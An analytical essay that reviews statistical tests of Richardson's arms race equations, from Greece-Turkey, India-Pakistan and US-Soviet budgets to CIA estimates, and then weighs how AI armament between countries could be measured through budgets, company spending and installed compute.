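The problem with k and a in Richardson's test is an example of the identification problem, in which different causes produce the same data. The runaway race from the earlier table, with k = 0.6, a = 0.5 and g = 10 on both sides, shows it exactly. Since the two countries start level and stay level, y always equals x, and each country's equation becomes:

dx/dt = 0.6x − 0.5x + 10 = 0.1x + 10

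A country with no rival can follow the same equation, dx/dt = 0.1x + 10. This happens if its government adds 10 units a year as a matter of policy and its arms industry, which gains influence as it grows, wins extra orders each year worth a tenth of the existing arsenal. Starting from zero, it too has 11 units after one year, 172 after ten and 639 after twenty. Two such countries would look just like a pair in an arms race, and more years of data would not distinguish the two cases, because the arsenals grow along identical paths.

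Smith mentions a military-industrial complex as a possible internal source of such growth, and notes that two countries' arms may also grow together because both countries are responding to a third. The peace researcher Dieter Senghaas went further and called the action-reaction account highly dubious, based on how particular weapons came into being. For the years before 1914, an article in Military Strategy Magazine argues that the great powers' strategies drove the arms race. All these accounts are compatible with Richardson's straight line.

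The accounts' predictions differ when something disturbs only one country. Suppose that after ten years, when both countries have 172 units, the first acquires 20 more from an ally. If the countries react to each other, the second now adds about 39 units a year instead of 27, and the first slows to 17 because its rival has not yet caught up. If they ignore each other, the second keeps adding 27 a year and the first speeds up to 29.

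When two budgets rise smoothly together, a regression can barely separate k from a. To detect reaction, researchers therefore need periods when the two sides' arms levels diverged, preferably for reasons unrelated to the rivalry.

### Short series and failed tests

Arms races seldom last long enough to provide many yearly observations. A regression's R-squared is the share of the variation in the data that the regression reproduces. Adding variables or removing years raises it, even if the model is wrong. In an example Rattinger gives, with six observations and four explanatory variables, R-squared must exceed 0.99 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

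Richardson's graph withstands this objection, because its R-squared is above 0.99 and the threshold for four points and one explanatory variable is about 0.90. But the threshold assumes that the points are independent, and they are not, because neighbouring points share a year's budget.

Errors that persist from year to year distort the estimates more. In the yearly equation, a share 1 − a of this year's arms carries over to the next, where a is the fatigue coefficient. Rattinger gives a formula for the bias from ignoring persistent errors in the extreme case where the equation includes no rival or other outside variable. If the true carry-over is 0.5 and half of each year's error also persists, the regression estimates a carry-over of 0.8, however many years of data the researcher has. The estimated fatigue coefficient is then 0.2 instead of 0.5. Including outside variables greatly reduces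 this bias. Rattinger also knew of no analysis of how well regressions work on short series from runaway processes, which are the races that worry people most.

Rattinger also suggests that the form of the equation may be at fault. In Richardson's version, a cut by one side lowers the other's arms by as much as an equal increase would raise them. Rattinger proposes models in which a country responds to increases but ignores reductions. A regression that forces the two responses to be equal would average them and might show little reaction.

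A negative result could mean that Richardson's idea is wrong, or that the researcher chose the wrong measure, delay or control variables, because every test examines them all together. For instance, a country might respond to its rival's missiles while its total budget follows soldiers' pay, so a test that uses total budgets could miss the response. Smith relates this to the Duhem-Quine problem, the philosophers' point that no experiment tests a hypothesis on its own.

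A researcher who expects to find an arms race can also keep changing the measure, the period and the controls until one appears. A single positive result is therefore weak evidence unless it holds up under other reasonable choices.

### The British naval standard

The naval rivalry before the First World War offers a different sort of evidence, because Britain had an explicit policy of matching the next two navies combined. Arms are measured by fleet size, and the policy itself gives the coefficient. Each ship that either of those navies added raised Britain's target by one, so k/a in the equations is 1.

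Whether such a race settles depends on how large a fleet the other side wants relative to Britain's. If only one of the two navies reacts to Britain, and it aims at two-thirds of the British fleet, then kl/ab is two-thirds and the fleets reach an equilibrium. If it aims at equality, kl/ab is 1 and the fleets never reach an equilibrium, as long as anything else adds to either side's target.

A stated rule largely avoids the identification problem, since the government has said what it is responding to, but the rule does not show how closely shipbuilding followed it. The standard also applied to whichever two navies were next largest, so it could require Britain to build against a country it had no quarrel with. Richardson's pre-war totals do not help here because they leave out Britain. Any German spending in response to the British fleet appears in his test as a response to France and Russia.

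### Greece and Turkey

Greece and Turkey seem a promising case for regression. Both belong to NATO, yet Greek governments have treated Turkey as their main threat, especially since it invaded Cyprus in 1974. Nikolaidou fitted Richardson's equations to the two countries' military spending from 1960 to 1996, in constant 1990 dollars.

Each dollar of Turkish spending was associated with a yearly increase in Greek spending that was 4 cents larger, and each dollar of Greek spending with a Turkish increase that was 11 cents larger. Neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero, nor were the fatigue coefficients (0.12 for Greece and 0.06 for Turkey). The equations accounted for only 9% of the variation in Greece's yearly changes and 4% in Turkey's. When Nikolaidou used the previous year's spending instead, she found no Granger causality in either direction.

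A single year had a larger effect on spending than the rival's budget did. In 1975, just after the invasion of Cyprus, Greek spending rose by about $720 million more than the equation predicted, and Turkish spending by about $1.2 billion more. Both governments were evidently responding to the crisis. A one-year jump in the grievance term could represent this response, but Richardson's grievance terms are constants.

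Her search for a long-run link shows how unstable such results can be. In the first version, a 1% increase in Turkish spending went with a 29% fall in Greek spending. After she added both countries' national incomes, the same increase went with a 4% rise. Neither figure is a believable description of policy. The link in the first version also disappeared when she represented the Cyprus crisis differently.

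Other researchers have disagreed about Greece and Turkey. According to Nikolaidou's review, Georgiou found no evidence of an arms race for 1958 to 1987, while Kollias and Makrydakis found systematic competition for 1950 to 1995. In an earlier study, Kollias got very poor results from Richardson's model, but when he used indices of military capability, he found that Greek spending depended on Turkish spending and on the relative size of the armed forces. This suggests the choice of measure may explain some of the failures. *Is there an arms race between Greece and Turkey?* (Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith, 2005) used more refined methods and found a connection between the two budgets, but not the kind Richardson's equations describe.

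Sola, Spagnolo and Smith (2000) drop the equations in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race* because of poor regression results. They treat the rivalry as a repeated game in which each country switches between two policies, a high or a low military share of national income, instead of responding continuously to its rival's level of arms.

### India and Pakistan

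The best regression evidence for the kind of arms race Richardson described comes from India and Pakistan. Smith reports a fairly stable action-reaction relationship between their military spending, in constant dollars, from 1962 to 1997. The relationship seems to have broken down afterwards, at about the time both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

*The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (Dunne and Smith, 2007) uses India and Pakistan as its main example of Richardson-type estimation. In its estimates for 1962 to 1996, India's military spending returns to a fixed multiple of Pakistan's after any disturbance. The multiple was about 2.0 using the figures available in 1999 and about 2.5 using revised figures for the same years. Extending the data to 2003 weakens the evidence for the link, unless the researcher allows the relationship to shift in 1996 and then follow a new trend. Such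 an adjustment can make nearly any broken relationship fit the data, so it doesn't explain why this one broke.

A fixed long-run multiple does not show that both sides react equally. Saadet Deger and Somnath Sen estimated separate equations for India and Pakistan from 1960 to 1985. Each extra dollar of Indian spending raised Pakistan's budget the following year by about 8 cents, which was statistically significant. India's response to Pakistan was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and India's spending depended more on its own national income. If that is right, Pakistan was racing India, while India mostly spent what it could afford. In Richardson's equations, such a pair is stable whenever both fatigue coefficients are positive, because the product of the reaction coefficients is zero.

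The breakdown after 1997 may have happened because nuclear weapons changed what each side needed, or because total budgets became a worse measure of the forces that concerned them. Carnegie Endowment (2012) points to a difference between their missile programmes. Pakistan was building missiles to deter a conventional Indian attack, while India was mainly strengthening its deterrent against China. If so, an equation that covers only India and Pakistan leaves out China, the rival that matters most to India.

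*Evidence of asymmetric cointegration between the military expenditures of India and Pakistan* (2008) notes that researchers have used many models and datasets but found little support for a clear-cut arms race between rivals.

### Many countries at once

Pooling data from many countries might reveal a reaction that the thirty or forty observations from a single pair are too few to show. Data covering several years for each of many countries are called a panel. The largest panel study considered here, *Determining Military Expenditures* (Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, 2009), covers 136 countries from 1988 to 2003. It measures military spending as a share of national income and controls for factors including income, population, war and democracy.

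The effect of rivals' spending was positive but tiny, and could be due to chance. A doubling of rivals' spending was associated with a rise of about half a per cent in the share of income a country spent on its military, so a country spending 3% would go to about 3.02%. An earlier study by two of the same researchers had found a strong effect using data from a different source.

Spending by all the countries that affect a nation's security, including friendly neighbours, had a clearer effect. In a smaller sample of 103 countries, a doubling of this spending was associated with a rise of almost 9% in the military share. Countries may be copying their neighbours' purchases, or a whole region may be responding to the same danger, such as terrorism or a nearby war, in which case spending would rise in parallel without the countries reacting to each other.

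Countries also differed widely around this small average. Dunne and colleagues estimated a separate response for each of 35 countries with rivals. Eight responses were significantly positive, including Turkey's, five were significantly negative, and the other 22 were not significant. Pakistan's was one of the negative ones, so its military spending as a share of income tended to fall when its rivals spent more, even though India and Pakistan are the pair with the best evidence for an arms race. These estimates use at most sixteen years of data per country, and they use shares of income, whereas the India-Pakistan studies used spending itself.

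Dunne and colleagues add that even the earlier India-Pakistan result depends on what the model includes. When the political scientist Ido Oren took account of how hostile each country's behaviour was towards the other, he no longer found an arms race.

Tests on individual pairs of developing countries also give mixed results. *Arms races in the developing world* (2002) applied causality tests to the military spending of potential adversaries. Some pairs behaved as if they were in an arms race, while in others each country's spending was independent of the other's.

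Dunne and Smith conclude that how strongly countries react to each other is unlikely to stay constant over time, and that two countries cannot be studied apart from their wider strategic setting. They still see some use in averages across countries, such as for estimating what one country's increase in spending costs others. But an average over pairs that respond in opposite directions describes individual pairs poorly, and a coefficient from one rivalry cannot be assumed to apply to another.

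## The record for US and Soviet military budgets

By the early 1980s, most researchers who had looked for a reaction to the Soviet Union in the American defence budget had failed to find one. The US-Soviet rivalry ought to suit Richardson's equations better than any other, because it lasted more than forty years, each government treated the other as its main enemy, and both bought weapons that had little use against anyone else. American officials also regularly pointed to Soviet spending when they asked Congress for money. Marra (1984), in *A Cybernetic Model of the U.S. Defense Expenditure Policy-Making Process*, called the failure to find a reaction counterintuitive and asked how far anyone should trust models that produced such a result.

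### The main tests, 1975 to 1983

Rattinger (1975), in *Armaments, Detente, and Bureaucracy*, examined the budgets of NATO's European members and of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, from 1950 onwards. He assumed that defence budgets are drawn up by large organisations that tend to ask for a little more each year whatever the enemy does. His model estimated how spending would grow from this bureaucratic momentum, then treated departures from that path as possible reactions to the other alliance. If a budget would have grown from 100 to 104 through momentum alone and the country spent 107, only the extra 3 could count as a reaction.

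In *Rüstung in Europa*, Rattinger looked back on his analysis of the two alliances and highlighted the strong trends on both sides and the lack of any appreciable effect of international tension on either side's increases. However, his procedure favours momentum as an explanation. If the two alliances' budgets both grow by 4% a year because each is keeping up with the other, the model attributes the whole 4% to bureaucratic habit. The analysis also left out the United States, which spent more than NATO's European members combined.

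*A Reactive Linkage Model of the U.S. Defense Expenditure Policymaking Process* (Ostrom 1978) gave the decade's main positive result. Ostrom combined the arms race model with accounts of how organisations make budgets. In his model, the armed services submit a request, the President recommends a budget, Congress appropriates money and the Department of Defense spends it. Each decision is the main input to the next. He fitted an equation to each step for 1954 to 1973 and found that the United States did react significantly to Soviet spending. He also found that Democratic presidents cut the services' requests more deeply than Republican ones, and that strongly negative public opinion reduced both the requests and what Congress granted.

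Splitting the process up can reveal responses to Soviet programmes that later cuts would obscure. If the services ask for an extra $5 billion because of a Soviet programme and the President removes $4 billion of it to hold down the deficit, a regression on final spending picks up only the remaining $1 billion. Ostrom's model also reproduced past budgets very accurately, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Congress usually appropriates close to what the President has just requested. Marra adds that Ostrom could not distinguish an arms race model from an organisational model in an earlier comparison.

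Majeski and Jones (1981), in *Arms Race Modeling*, considered two possible reasons why Richardson's model had seldom fitted well. The countries might not have been racing, or they might have been racing in a way his equations did not describe. Majeski and Jones ran causality tests on twelve pairs of spending series that other writers had proposed as arms races. In most pairs, the two series were independent. Where they did find a connection, the usual form of Richardson's equations did not fit it.

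The second finding is more damaging to Richardson because it concerns the pairs that seemed to be racing. The first is easier to question, since tests on two or three decades of yearly figures can miss a real reaction. If a country adds 10 cents for each dollar its rival spends, and the standard error of the estimate is 6 cents, a test at the usual 5% level will miss the reaction about six times in ten. The tests can also show a reaction where none exists. Testing twelve pairs in both directions takes 24 tests, and about one would look significant by luck.

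Cusack and Ward (1981), in *Military Spending in the United States, Soviet Union, and the People's Republic*, compared two explanations of American, Soviet and Chinese military budgets, a modified Richardson model and the view that governments use military spending to manage the economy and win support at home. They used yearly changes in spending instead of its level, and found no relationship between American and Soviet changes. They wrote that the idea that American spending reacts to Soviet spending "is not empirically vindicated", and thought political and economic cycles explained spending better. However, Marra notes that there is little evidence that presidents time defence spending to suit elections.

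Stephen Majeski returned to the subject in 1983 with a study of how the American government sets its defence budget. Using total spending, he found that the Soviet figure "appears to have no effect" on the process, and he attributed the budget's inertia to domestic causes. At least three other teams reached similar conclusions between 1979 and 1983. But one of them, William Domke and his colleagues, also found that American spending grew faster when East-West tension increased, an effect Rattinger had looked for in Europe but not found.

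Most of these studies were about the American budget. They offer much less evidence on whether Soviet planners reacted to the United States, and Richardson's spiral requires each side to react to the other.

### What last year's budget explains

The only finding nearly all the studies shared was that the best guide to a defence budget is an earlier figure: last year's total, the previous decision in the same year's process, or a fixed share of all government spending. This is unsurprising, because most of the money goes on people, bases and weapons the government has already ordered, and officials with thousands of items to settle usually start from what they spent before.

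The implications for whether each side reacted to its rival are less clear. Suppose a budget starts at 100 and grows by 3 a year on average for 25 years, with unpredictable departures of about 4 either way. Last year's budget will then account for roughly 97% of the variation in this year's. Even if the rival caused every departure, adding its spending to the regression could raise that figure by only three percentage points. The rival might also be causing the average growth of 3 a year. Marra asks whether such a fit is a statistical explanation or a substantive one, and suggests that the apparent inertia may come partly from using total spending.

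A slow reaction is particularly easy to overlook. If nine-tenths of each year's budget carries over and the reaction coefficient is 0.05, a permanent Soviet increase of $10 billion adds only $0.5 billion to the American budget in the first year, which nobody would notice in a budget of $150 billion. The addition grows to about $2 billion after five years and eventually to $5 billion, half the Soviet increase. A researcher who looks only at the immediate effect would call this reaction negligible, even though it would matter a great deal over twenty years.

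Inertia can't fully explain the missing reaction, so this defence of Richardson is only partial. Cusack and Ward looked at yearly changes in budgets instead of levels, which removes most of the inertia, and still found no reaction. Their test was not a strong one either, because yearly changes are noisier than levels.

Many of the studies also left out the Korean War, when American military spending more than tripled in three years, on the grounds that it was too unusual to fit a general model. Marra saw no good reason for this and included the war in his analysis, which covers the fiscal years 1947 to 1980. Like Ostrom, he modelled the services, the President, Congress and the Department of Defense separately. He assumed that officials attend to a few things in order of importance, so he fitted one set of variables first and used the next set to explain what remained. He found that all four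 responded to conditions abroad, including Soviet behaviour, as well as to domestic ones. The order of the variables affects the results, because this method attributes any effect that earlier and later variables could both explain to the earlier ones. Still, his result suggests that some of the earlier failures came from how researchers had set up the problem.

### The CIA's estimates of Soviet spending

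All these tests needed a yearly figure for Soviet military spending, and no reliable one existed. The Soviet government published a single budget line for defence, about 17 billion rubles a year throughout the 1970s, which Western analysts regarded as a small part of the true total. Taken at face value, it implied that the Soviet Union was not increasing its military spending. Researchers relied instead on outside estimates, mainly those of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA).

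The CIA used satellite photographs and other intelligence to count Soviet missiles, ships, aircraft, tanks and soldiers, then multiplied each count by a price and added up the results. It did this in both dollars and rubles. The dollar version showed what it would cost the United States to buy and run the same forces, and was meant for comparing the size of the two countries' military efforts. The ruble version showed what the forces cost the Soviet Union, and was meant for judging the burden on its economy.

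Estimating Soviet military spending in dollars could mislead. Suppose the Soviet Union has four million soldiers and analysts price each at an American soldier's pay of $10,000, for a total of $40 billion, although Soviet conscripts earn almost nothing. If Congress raises American pay to $12,000, the estimate rises by $8 billion without any change in the Soviet army. Repricing every year in the series at the new rate avoids this problem, but a researcher who joins figures from successive reports will record a sudden Soviet buildup that did not happen.

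In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its ruble estimates of Soviet military spending for the first half of the decade, from 6–8% of national product to 11–13%. Richard Nixon later complained that American presidents had entered arms control talks with figures only half as large as those the agency eventually settled on. This was true but easy to misunderstand, because nearly all of the increase came from prices and very little from the number of weapons. The analysts had learned that Soviet weapons cost far more rubles than they had assumed. In Richardson's terms, the revision changed the estimated burden of Soviet arms more than their estimated level, and a heavier burden might even have been reassuring.

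Bad figures could explain why the tests found no reaction if the errors differ from year to year. If such errors vary as much as the true figures do around their trend, a regression will on average estimate the reaction at half its real size, and with so few years it may well find nothing significant. Doubling every figure in a series, by contrast, would halve the estimated reaction coefficient but leave its statistical significance unchanged.

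*Defense budget interactions revisited* (Shishko, 1977), a RAND Corporation study, used the new CIA figures to re-estimate an existing model of how American, Soviet and Chinese military budgets affect one another. It used both the original technique and one that allows for all three budgets influencing each other at the same time. Even with the better figures, neither technique gave estimates that could help the United States choose a strategy for long-term competition.

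A revised series may also be the wrong one to use, because an American official preparing the budget in 1972 could respond only to what the government believed at the time. Ostrom and Marra (1986), in *U.S. Defense Spending and the Soviet Estimate*, therefore modeled the American response to estimated Soviet spending, with several decision steps and public opinion included. This time they found a clear reaction, and they concluded that it was directly responsible for a very substantial part of the increases in American military spending after 1978.

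This is probably the best statistical evidence that the United States reacted to Soviet budgets, and it fits what people involved in the debate remember. Walsh's *Expenditure Debate* describes the considerable effect of figures comparing rising Soviet spending with falling American spending. People paid less attention to what the Soviet Union got for its money, which was often less than the sums implied.

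But the result depends heavily on a single episode. American spending fell after the Vietnam War and rose again at the end of the 1970s, around the time of the Iranian revolution, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the election of Ronald Reagan. Public opinion, measured at several lags, and one control variable are enough to predict the yearly changes in American defence outlays from the mid-1960s through the 1980s. Voters may have been responding to the CIA's estimates of Soviet spending, in which case the reaction worked partly through public opinion. Or they may have been responding to Iran and Afghanistan, in which case the budgets would have risen without any new CIA figures.

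The estimates were wrong again. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet military spending had grown by about 2% a year since 1976, not the 4 or 5% it had previously reported, and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown at all. If Ostrom and Marra are right, much of the American buildup was a response to Soviet growth that mostly wasn't happening. Richardson's equation can describe this if y is the rival's arms as a government perceives them. But then the two equations no longer form a closed system, because perceived arms can rise while actual arms stay the same. The model would need a third equation for perceived arms.

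### Stockpiles instead of budgets

Michael Ward, who had worked with Cusack on the 1981 study, later argued that researchers should have looked at weapons stockpiles as well as budgets. Each side worries about the other's missiles and tanks, and the other's budget matters only because of what it buys. Ward built a model in which each superpower sets its budget according to the balance of strategic and conventional forces, and fitted it to data for 1952 to 1978. He argued that there seemed to be no race when he looked at budgets alone, because Soviet spending rose each year whatever the United States did. When he included stockpiles, the Soviet Union appeared to be racing to catch up.

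Suppose the United States has 1,000 missiles and spends the same amount each year to maintain them. The Soviet Union starts with 300 and each year buys enough to close a fifth of the gap, so it adds 140 missiles in the first year, 112 in the second and about 90 in the third. Soviet purchases depend on the American arsenal, but American purchases never change, so a regression of one country's purchases on the other's can't detect the connection.

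The Soviet rule in this example is Richardson's equation with a reaction coefficient and a fatigue coefficient of 0.2. In that equation, a country's purchases depend on the rival's stock, whereas tests that use budgets for both variables check whether purchases depend on the rival's purchases. Richardson used budgets himself, so it is hard to blame his successors for doing the same, but their failed tests are weaker evidence against the equations if x is a stock.

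The history partly fits Ward's account. The United States stopped adding intercontinental ballistic missiles in 1967, when it had 1,054. The Soviet Union had fewer but was building quickly. It passed the American total around the end of the decade and went on to about 1,600 by the mid-1970s, more than it needed if it only wanted to catch up.

Defenders of the idea can reply that the United States was by then putting several warheads on each missile, so it was still ahead in warheads, and that Soviet planners also had to consider British, French and Chinese weapons. Both replies are reasonable, but they show that the gap can be defined in many ways. Anyone modelling total forces must also decide how many tanks are worth one missile, so Ward's result may depend on the definitions he chose.

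### Rivals who anticipate each other

In 1988 John Williams and Michael McGinnis proposed that if the rivals were intelligent, one should expect tests to find no reaction. Most tests look for a delayed response, in which Soviet spending last year changes American spending this year. But a government that plans ahead forecasts what its rival will do and acts on the forecast, rather than waiting for last year's figures. Williams and McGinnis called this "sophisticated reaction".

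Suppose American planners learn in 1970 that the Soviet Union will expand its forces steadily for the next five years. If they dislike sudden changes, they raise the budget at once to a level that suits the whole period. After that, they change it only when they learn something new. Soviet spending in 1971 does not change the American budget in 1972, because the planners have already allowed for it. In a regression that predicts the 1972 American budget from the 1971 one, adding Soviet spending for 1971 does not improve the prediction, even though the Soviet plan caused the American increase.

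On this theory, when Soviet spending is higher than anyone could have forecast, American spending should be too, in the same year or as soon as the news arrives. McGinnis and Williams (1989), in *Change and Stability in Superpower Rivalry*, examined this with vector autoregressions, which predict each of several series from the past values of all of them. The series included both countries' military spending, American national product and the countries' diplomatic hostility towards each other. McGinnis and Williams concluded that the results were consistent with two states that each form rational expectations about the other. In their account, officials and interest groups within each state use forecasts of threats and costs against each other in domestic debates, and the resulting policies resemble those of a single rational decision-maker.

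In the grants database Grantome, they describe a research project on the same subject and acknowledge that statistical tests had found little hard evidence that the superpowers reacted to each other. The theory can explain this, but a simpler explanation is that there was no reaction, since two countries that ignored each other would also show no delayed response. Unexpected changes in both budgets in the same year are better evidence of a reaction, but a crisis over Berlin or Korea could raise both without either government responding to the other's arms.

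The theory also allows forecasts to be wrong, but not in the same direction year after year when better information is available. The CIA underestimated the ruble cost of Soviet forces until 1976 and then overestimated their growth until 1983. Governments with forecasts like these would have had large, belated surprises, and might have shown some delayed reaction after all. Ostrom and Marra's result for the years after 1978 looks rather like a delayed reaction.

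### Individual weapon programmes

The history of a particular weapon can show a reaction that total budgets hide. In the late 1950s, American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap", and in 1961 his administration sped up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes. In September of that year, a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles in the years that followed.

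The history of multiple warheads is similar. The United States developed missiles that could each strike several targets partly because it expected the Soviet Union to build extensive missile defences, which more warheads would overwhelm. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 then limited such defences to a token level, but the United States continued to deploy the new warheads. In both cases, expectations about the rival's weapons helped to start a programme, which continued after those expectations proved wrong or the reason for the programme disappeared. This fits Rattinger's suggestion that a country may respond to increases in its rival's arms but ignore reductions.

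Trachtenberg and colleagues use a longer series of such cases to argue against the idea of an arms race led by the United States. Their 2021 study reviews the main turning points in American nuclear policy from the end of the 1960s, including the decision to forgo missile defences, the buildup of the 1980s and Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. They also interviewed former officials, including Franklin Miller, who had worked at the Pentagon and the White House. Miller told them that the United States had reduced its land-based missiles to one warhead each and that the Soviets had not followed. They say other cases directly contradicted the theory, because American action was followed by Soviet inaction or the reverse.

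The study's publisher, the National Institute for Public Policy, supports modernising American nuclear forces, and the authors say they want to correct an argument that opponents of modernisation use. Two foundations, Smith Richardson and Sarah Scaife, paid for the study. The interviewees were mostly former American officials, who had defended these programmes in office and could not know directly why Soviet leaders made their decisions. The authors also chose the cases themselves, so the study can show that the simple story is often wrong, but not how often.

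Some of the paper's evidence is stronger than a sceptic might expect, given its authors' position. The paper cites a 1995 study for the Pentagon by John Hines and others, which concluded that the size of the Soviet buildup came mainly from the needs of the defence industry, whose managers had to keep production steady. But the study also found that the Soviets responded to American advances in technology. The paper also quotes the official American history of the strategic competition up to 1972, which rejects sweeping generalisations about both action-reaction cycles and fixed Soviet designs, and finds "complex patterns of mutual influence".

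Ward's argument exposes a weakness in their budget evidence. They quote the strategist Richard Foster, who observed in 1969 that the Soviet Union was spending $16 to 18 billion a year on strategic forces and that this was rising sharply, while US spending was down to $8 or 9 billion. Foster saw no sign that the Soviets were reacting to American spending. But American spending had fallen partly because the new missiles were already in their silos, so a Soviet planner who was concerned about those missiles had as much reason to build in 1969 as before.

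Bruce Blair and two co-authors argued in 2018 that surplus American weapons give adversaries both a reason and an excuse to keep larger forces than they need. This is close to McNamara's view of 1967. It doesn't require the United States to have started the race, only that each side's weapons make it harder for the other to cut back. This effect would be hard to find in the record, because it concerns reductions that governments decided not to make.

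Trachtenberg and colleagues deny less than their title suggests, since they explain many American decisions as responses to the Soviet buildup. A speaker at an event held by the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) went further and described American initiatives since the 1960s as reactions to opponents' weapons and aggressive foreign policies. This is still an action-reaction account, although only the United States reacts in it.

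### A one-sided reaction

If this account is right and the United States reacted to the Soviet Union but not the other way round, then k is positive and l is zero in Richardson's equations. The pair is then normally stable, as in Deger and Sen's estimates for India and Pakistan. American arms follow Soviet arms, while Soviet arms depend on Soviet grievances and costs. There is no spiral, and American restraint would not slow the Soviet buildup, as Harold Brown told Congress in 1979. Two years later, Brown named the Soviet Union as the most significant threat his budget had to meet, which is compatible with his earlier statement because it concerns American rather than Soviet behaviour.

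For this version, there is reasonably good evidence that the United States responded to estimated Soviet strength in the late 1970s and that both sides responded to particular weapons. The evidence on what Soviet planners thought is weak, because the statistical studies concentrated on the American budget and had only estimates of the Soviet one. Because the Soviets responded to American technology, l may have been above zero for the quality of weapons even if it was close to zero for total spending.

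Little evidence supports Richardson's equations with the same coefficients throughout the Cold War. Smith reports that most surveys of the statistical literature find only limited evidence for stable equations of this type, whether researchers measure military spending or capability. He suggests that arms races may depend too much on particular historical decisions to follow general laws, and that the model may be most useful for the questions it raises. That seems fair for the superpowers. The equations led researchers to ask whether each side was watching budgets or weapons, and whether it responded to what the other side had or to what it expected the other side to have. The answers changed between 1950 and 1990.

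The end of the rivalry shows the same difficulty. Late in 1988 the Soviet Union began to withdraw forces from Eastern Europe without waiting for the West to do the same, and by one estimate its military power fell by about a fifth by the end of the decade. American military spending then fell by roughly a third in real terms over the following decade. These cuts look like the reaction to Soviet restraint that was missing from so many regressions, but hostility between the two governments faded in the same years, so a fall in the American grievance term could also have produced them.

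## What would count as armament in AI

Researchers who studied the superpowers argued over whether to measure arms by budgets or by weapons. For AI, an analyst could choose from at least six measures: government spending on AI, military spending on AI, company investment, the compute each side has, the compute needed to train its largest models, and the capability of those models.

Richardson's equations need one number for each rival. The two numbers can be in different units, but the conversion rate between them has to stay constant. Each rival also needs a fair idea of the other's number, since it can't react to what it doesn't know about. Budgets and missiles met these conditions only roughly, as the trouble with measuring Soviet spending showed, and most measures of AI fail at least one of them badly.

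### Government and military budgets

Richardson measured armament by government budgets, so government AI budgets are a natural measure to start with. They are flows that ministries and legislatures set, and a rival can read whatever a government publishes. But they leave out private spending, which makes up most of the money spent on AI.

Governments also state their plans in units that are hard to compare. ICDS (2025), an Estonian defence think tank, reports that a Chinese state project called "East Data, West Computing" aimed to raise national computing capacity to 300 exaflops (300 billion billion calculations per second) in 2025. The target is for 32-bit calculations, whereas most estimates of AI compute count less precise 8-bit calculations, which chips perform much faster. If the target were misread as 8-bit, it would equal about 150,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, less than twice what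 a single Huawei site now holds, but the true equivalent is far higher.

Military AI budgets come closest to what Richardson meant by arms, but they are the hardest to observe. China publishes a yearly defence total without a separate figure for AI, so there is no official Chinese figure to compare with an American one. Even if both countries published full accounts, analysts would have to decide what counts as AI spending. If a drone costs $100,000 and its guidance software $5,000, the AI budget could include either sum. Armed forces can also use models that private companies paid to develop, so their AI could improve a great deal while their own spending hardly changed.

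### What companies spend

Capital expenditure covers far more of the money. It is a flow that company boards decide, and rivals can track it in the quarterly reports of listed American firms. Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimates that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. The four American firms would therefore spend about 37 times as much per year as Alibaba, but this does not compare the two countries because it leaves out all other Chinese companies.

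These sums also include more than AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) explains that the big cloud firms do not separate AI from conventional services such as web hosting, which probably still bring in most of their cloud revenue. The labs that train the models are even harder to assess, because several are divisions of companies like Google and Meta that do not report the labs' costs separately.

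Capital expenditure misses compute that a firm rents. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gets much of its compute this way. *Our latest work*, a list of findings from the industry research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Adding this spending to the capital expenditure of Amazon, one of Anthropic's main suppliers, would count some chips twice, once when Amazon bought them and again when Anthropic rented them. Leaving it out would make a leading lab appear to have almost no armament.

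There is also very little history to work with. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, studied about 500 large American companies from 2016 to 2025 and found that the technology sector's widely reported capital spending came from fewer than half a dozen firms over two years. A regression on national totals would describe the decisions of a few boards, with fewer yearly observations than Richardson had for 1909 to 1913.

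### Installed compute

Installed compute is a stock, like the missiles that Ward thought researchers should have counted. Analysts usually measure it in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100. By this measure, Huawei's Ascend 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 H100s and Nvidia's B300 to about 2.5.

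Even this unit requires a choice about what to measure, because a chip's memory and its links to other chips also affect how useful it is. Epoch AI estimates that the world's 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold.

The distinction between stock and flow matters less for AI compute than it did for missiles. The world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, roughly 70% of the compute in place at the end of a year is less than a year old. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. A country that stopped buying chips would keep its stock,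 but its share of the world total would fall by more than half within a year.

Companies decide how much compute to install, but American export controls limit which chips Chinese firms can buy, so China's stock depends partly on decisions in Washington. Richardson's equations do not allow for this, because each side in them can change only its own arms.

A rival can see much of this stock from above. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest in China. They counted cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and from that estimated how much power the computers inside could draw. Blurred fan blades and water vapour above a cooling tower suggested which buildings were running. They inferred which chips were inside from estimates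 of Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months for installation.

The result for Horinger was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site in the world. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, the interval runs from about 3% to 12% of that site's compute.

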